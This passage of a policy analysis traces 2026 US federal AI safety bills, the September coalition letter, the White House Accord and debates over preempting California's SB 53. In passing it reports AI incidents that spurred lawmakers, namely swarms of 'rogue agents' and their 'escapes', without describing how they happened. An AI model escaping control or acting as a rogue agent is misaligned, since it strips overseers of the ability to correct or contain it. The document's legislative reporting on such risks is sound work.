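The attack on Hugging Face was the best known of several incidents that summer. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products might threaten humanity's existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how these warnings revived stalled bills.

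Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. The senators demanded a vote on it, and a year after introducing it they wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill with a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, requiring a human-operated kill switch.

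On 16 September seven House Democrats and three House Republicans, including Trahan, Obernolte and Lieu, asked House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots". The group argued that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills that the House could take up at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

The leaders were not persuaded. Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX".

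In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the most demanding proposal, a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws, Stan reports, citing Reuters. It would have revived the safety duty that California gave up in 2024 and overridden the laws that California, New York and Illinois passed instead.

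The negotiators never published a text. They disagreed over who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they were also divided over how far the law should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote on amendments would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party could proceed alone.

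### The letter of 16 September

On the day the ten House members wrote to their leaders, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. They argued that companies' openness about frontier development would keep falling short until Congress paired it with binding standards. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they called for enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits of models, and a federal law that sets minimum requirements and leaves states free to go further.

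The signatories were:

- *AI safety and policy groups:* the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project.
- *Consumer, technology and economic groups:* Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, Public Knowledge, the Tech Oversight Project, Design It For Us, Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action.
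- *Other groups:* Common Cause, CommonDefense.us, Humans in Control, the Institute for Family Studies and Issue One.
- *Individuals:* Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project; Girish Sastry of Guidelight; and the AI researcher Alexander Turner.

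No AI developer signed. Public Knowledge had already endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding to federal rules on disclosure, audits and incidents. So the group was now asking the Senate for more than it had accepted from the House.

The letter calls transparency through companies' voluntary agreements inadequate, and it does not name SB 53. But it says that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow their own safety commitments. By then, California had been enforcing SB 53, which was meant to show whether they do, for more than eight months.

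The signatories did not settle who should carry out the audits. ARI's own plan, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, says the government must do them at first because no independent private market for audits exists yet. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private firms from the start.

### The White House Accord

Trump called the danger from AI a hoax on 14 September. On 29 September he signed an agreement about that danger, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Its title reflects an order issued the same day that told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

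The practical terms came on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

On paper, the commitments bring audits a year before Illinois requires them, and to more companies than have publicly accepted duties under SB 53. But the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards, and because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses the deadline would be embarrassed but not fined. If a developer falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its precautions against catastrophe, California could treat the claim as a misleading statement under SB 53. For now, SB 53 is one of the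 few ways to hold a company to a promise made in Washington, so a federal law that preempted it would have to provide another.

### The federal bills in December 2026

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Disclosure and outside checks; three-year preemption | Draft of 4 June, whose frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, audits and emergency orders; preempts state laws on the same subjects | In two House committees since 23 July |
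| Senate draft | Duty of care and power to block models; preempts state AI laws | Talks at a standstill on 29 September, with no published text |
| S. 2938 | Federal programme to evaluate advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, outside checks and emergency powers; leaves states free to go further | Outline of 19 November, with the bill's text still to come |
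| S. 1792 | Whistleblower protection | In a Senate committee, and proposed as an amendment to the defense bill |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits over harm by AI agents | Discussion draft of 7 October |

Any of these bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress.

The SAFE AI Act is the newest proposal, and its sponsors have dropped preemption to get a bill. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, wrote the outline with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Maloy's support suggests that some Republicans value their own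 states' powers more than a single national rule.

### Floor or ceiling

So far, federal proposals have built on the state laws. The House drafts of 2026 and the outline of the SAFE AI Act both start with SB 53's requirements and add to them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law, and suggested that the modest laws could be a blueprint for federal legislation. That account is fair up to June 2026, where its analysis ends, but it fits the autumn less well, when senators were discussing a duty of care that no state had managed to enact.

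The laws could still become a ceiling if Congress copied their main duties, barred states from adding more and then lost interest. Bullock objects to the June draft because of this danger, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. The FRONTIER Act reduces the danger by letting officials update the requirements for frameworks, but its preemption never expires.

Supporters of preemption have also offered more over time. In 2025 they offered states nothing in return. In June 2026 they offered outside checks and daily fines, in July emergency orders, and in September a duty of care with a power to block releases. The state laws account for part of this change, because Congress had little reason to make concessions until states had rules that companies wanted to replace with a single standard. Mythos, the Fable 5 order and the attack on Hugging Face account for the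 rest, and probably for most of the increase after June.

Seven of the 20 organisations in the coalition that wrote to the Senate had signed the June 2025 letter supporting S. 1792. Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, Common Sense Media had supported it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had sponsored SB 1047. Campaigning for modest bills kept these groups working together and gave them laws to defend, but it did not persuade them that modest laws were enough. Several had wanted something stronger since 2024.

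The incidents drew wider attention in Congress. S. 2938 had been pending for a year before its sponsors could point to rogue agents, and Houchin, Beyer and the ten House members all cited the escapes as their reason for urgency. SB 53 did little to reveal those escapes, and most of the evidence that influenced Congress in 2026 came through other channels.
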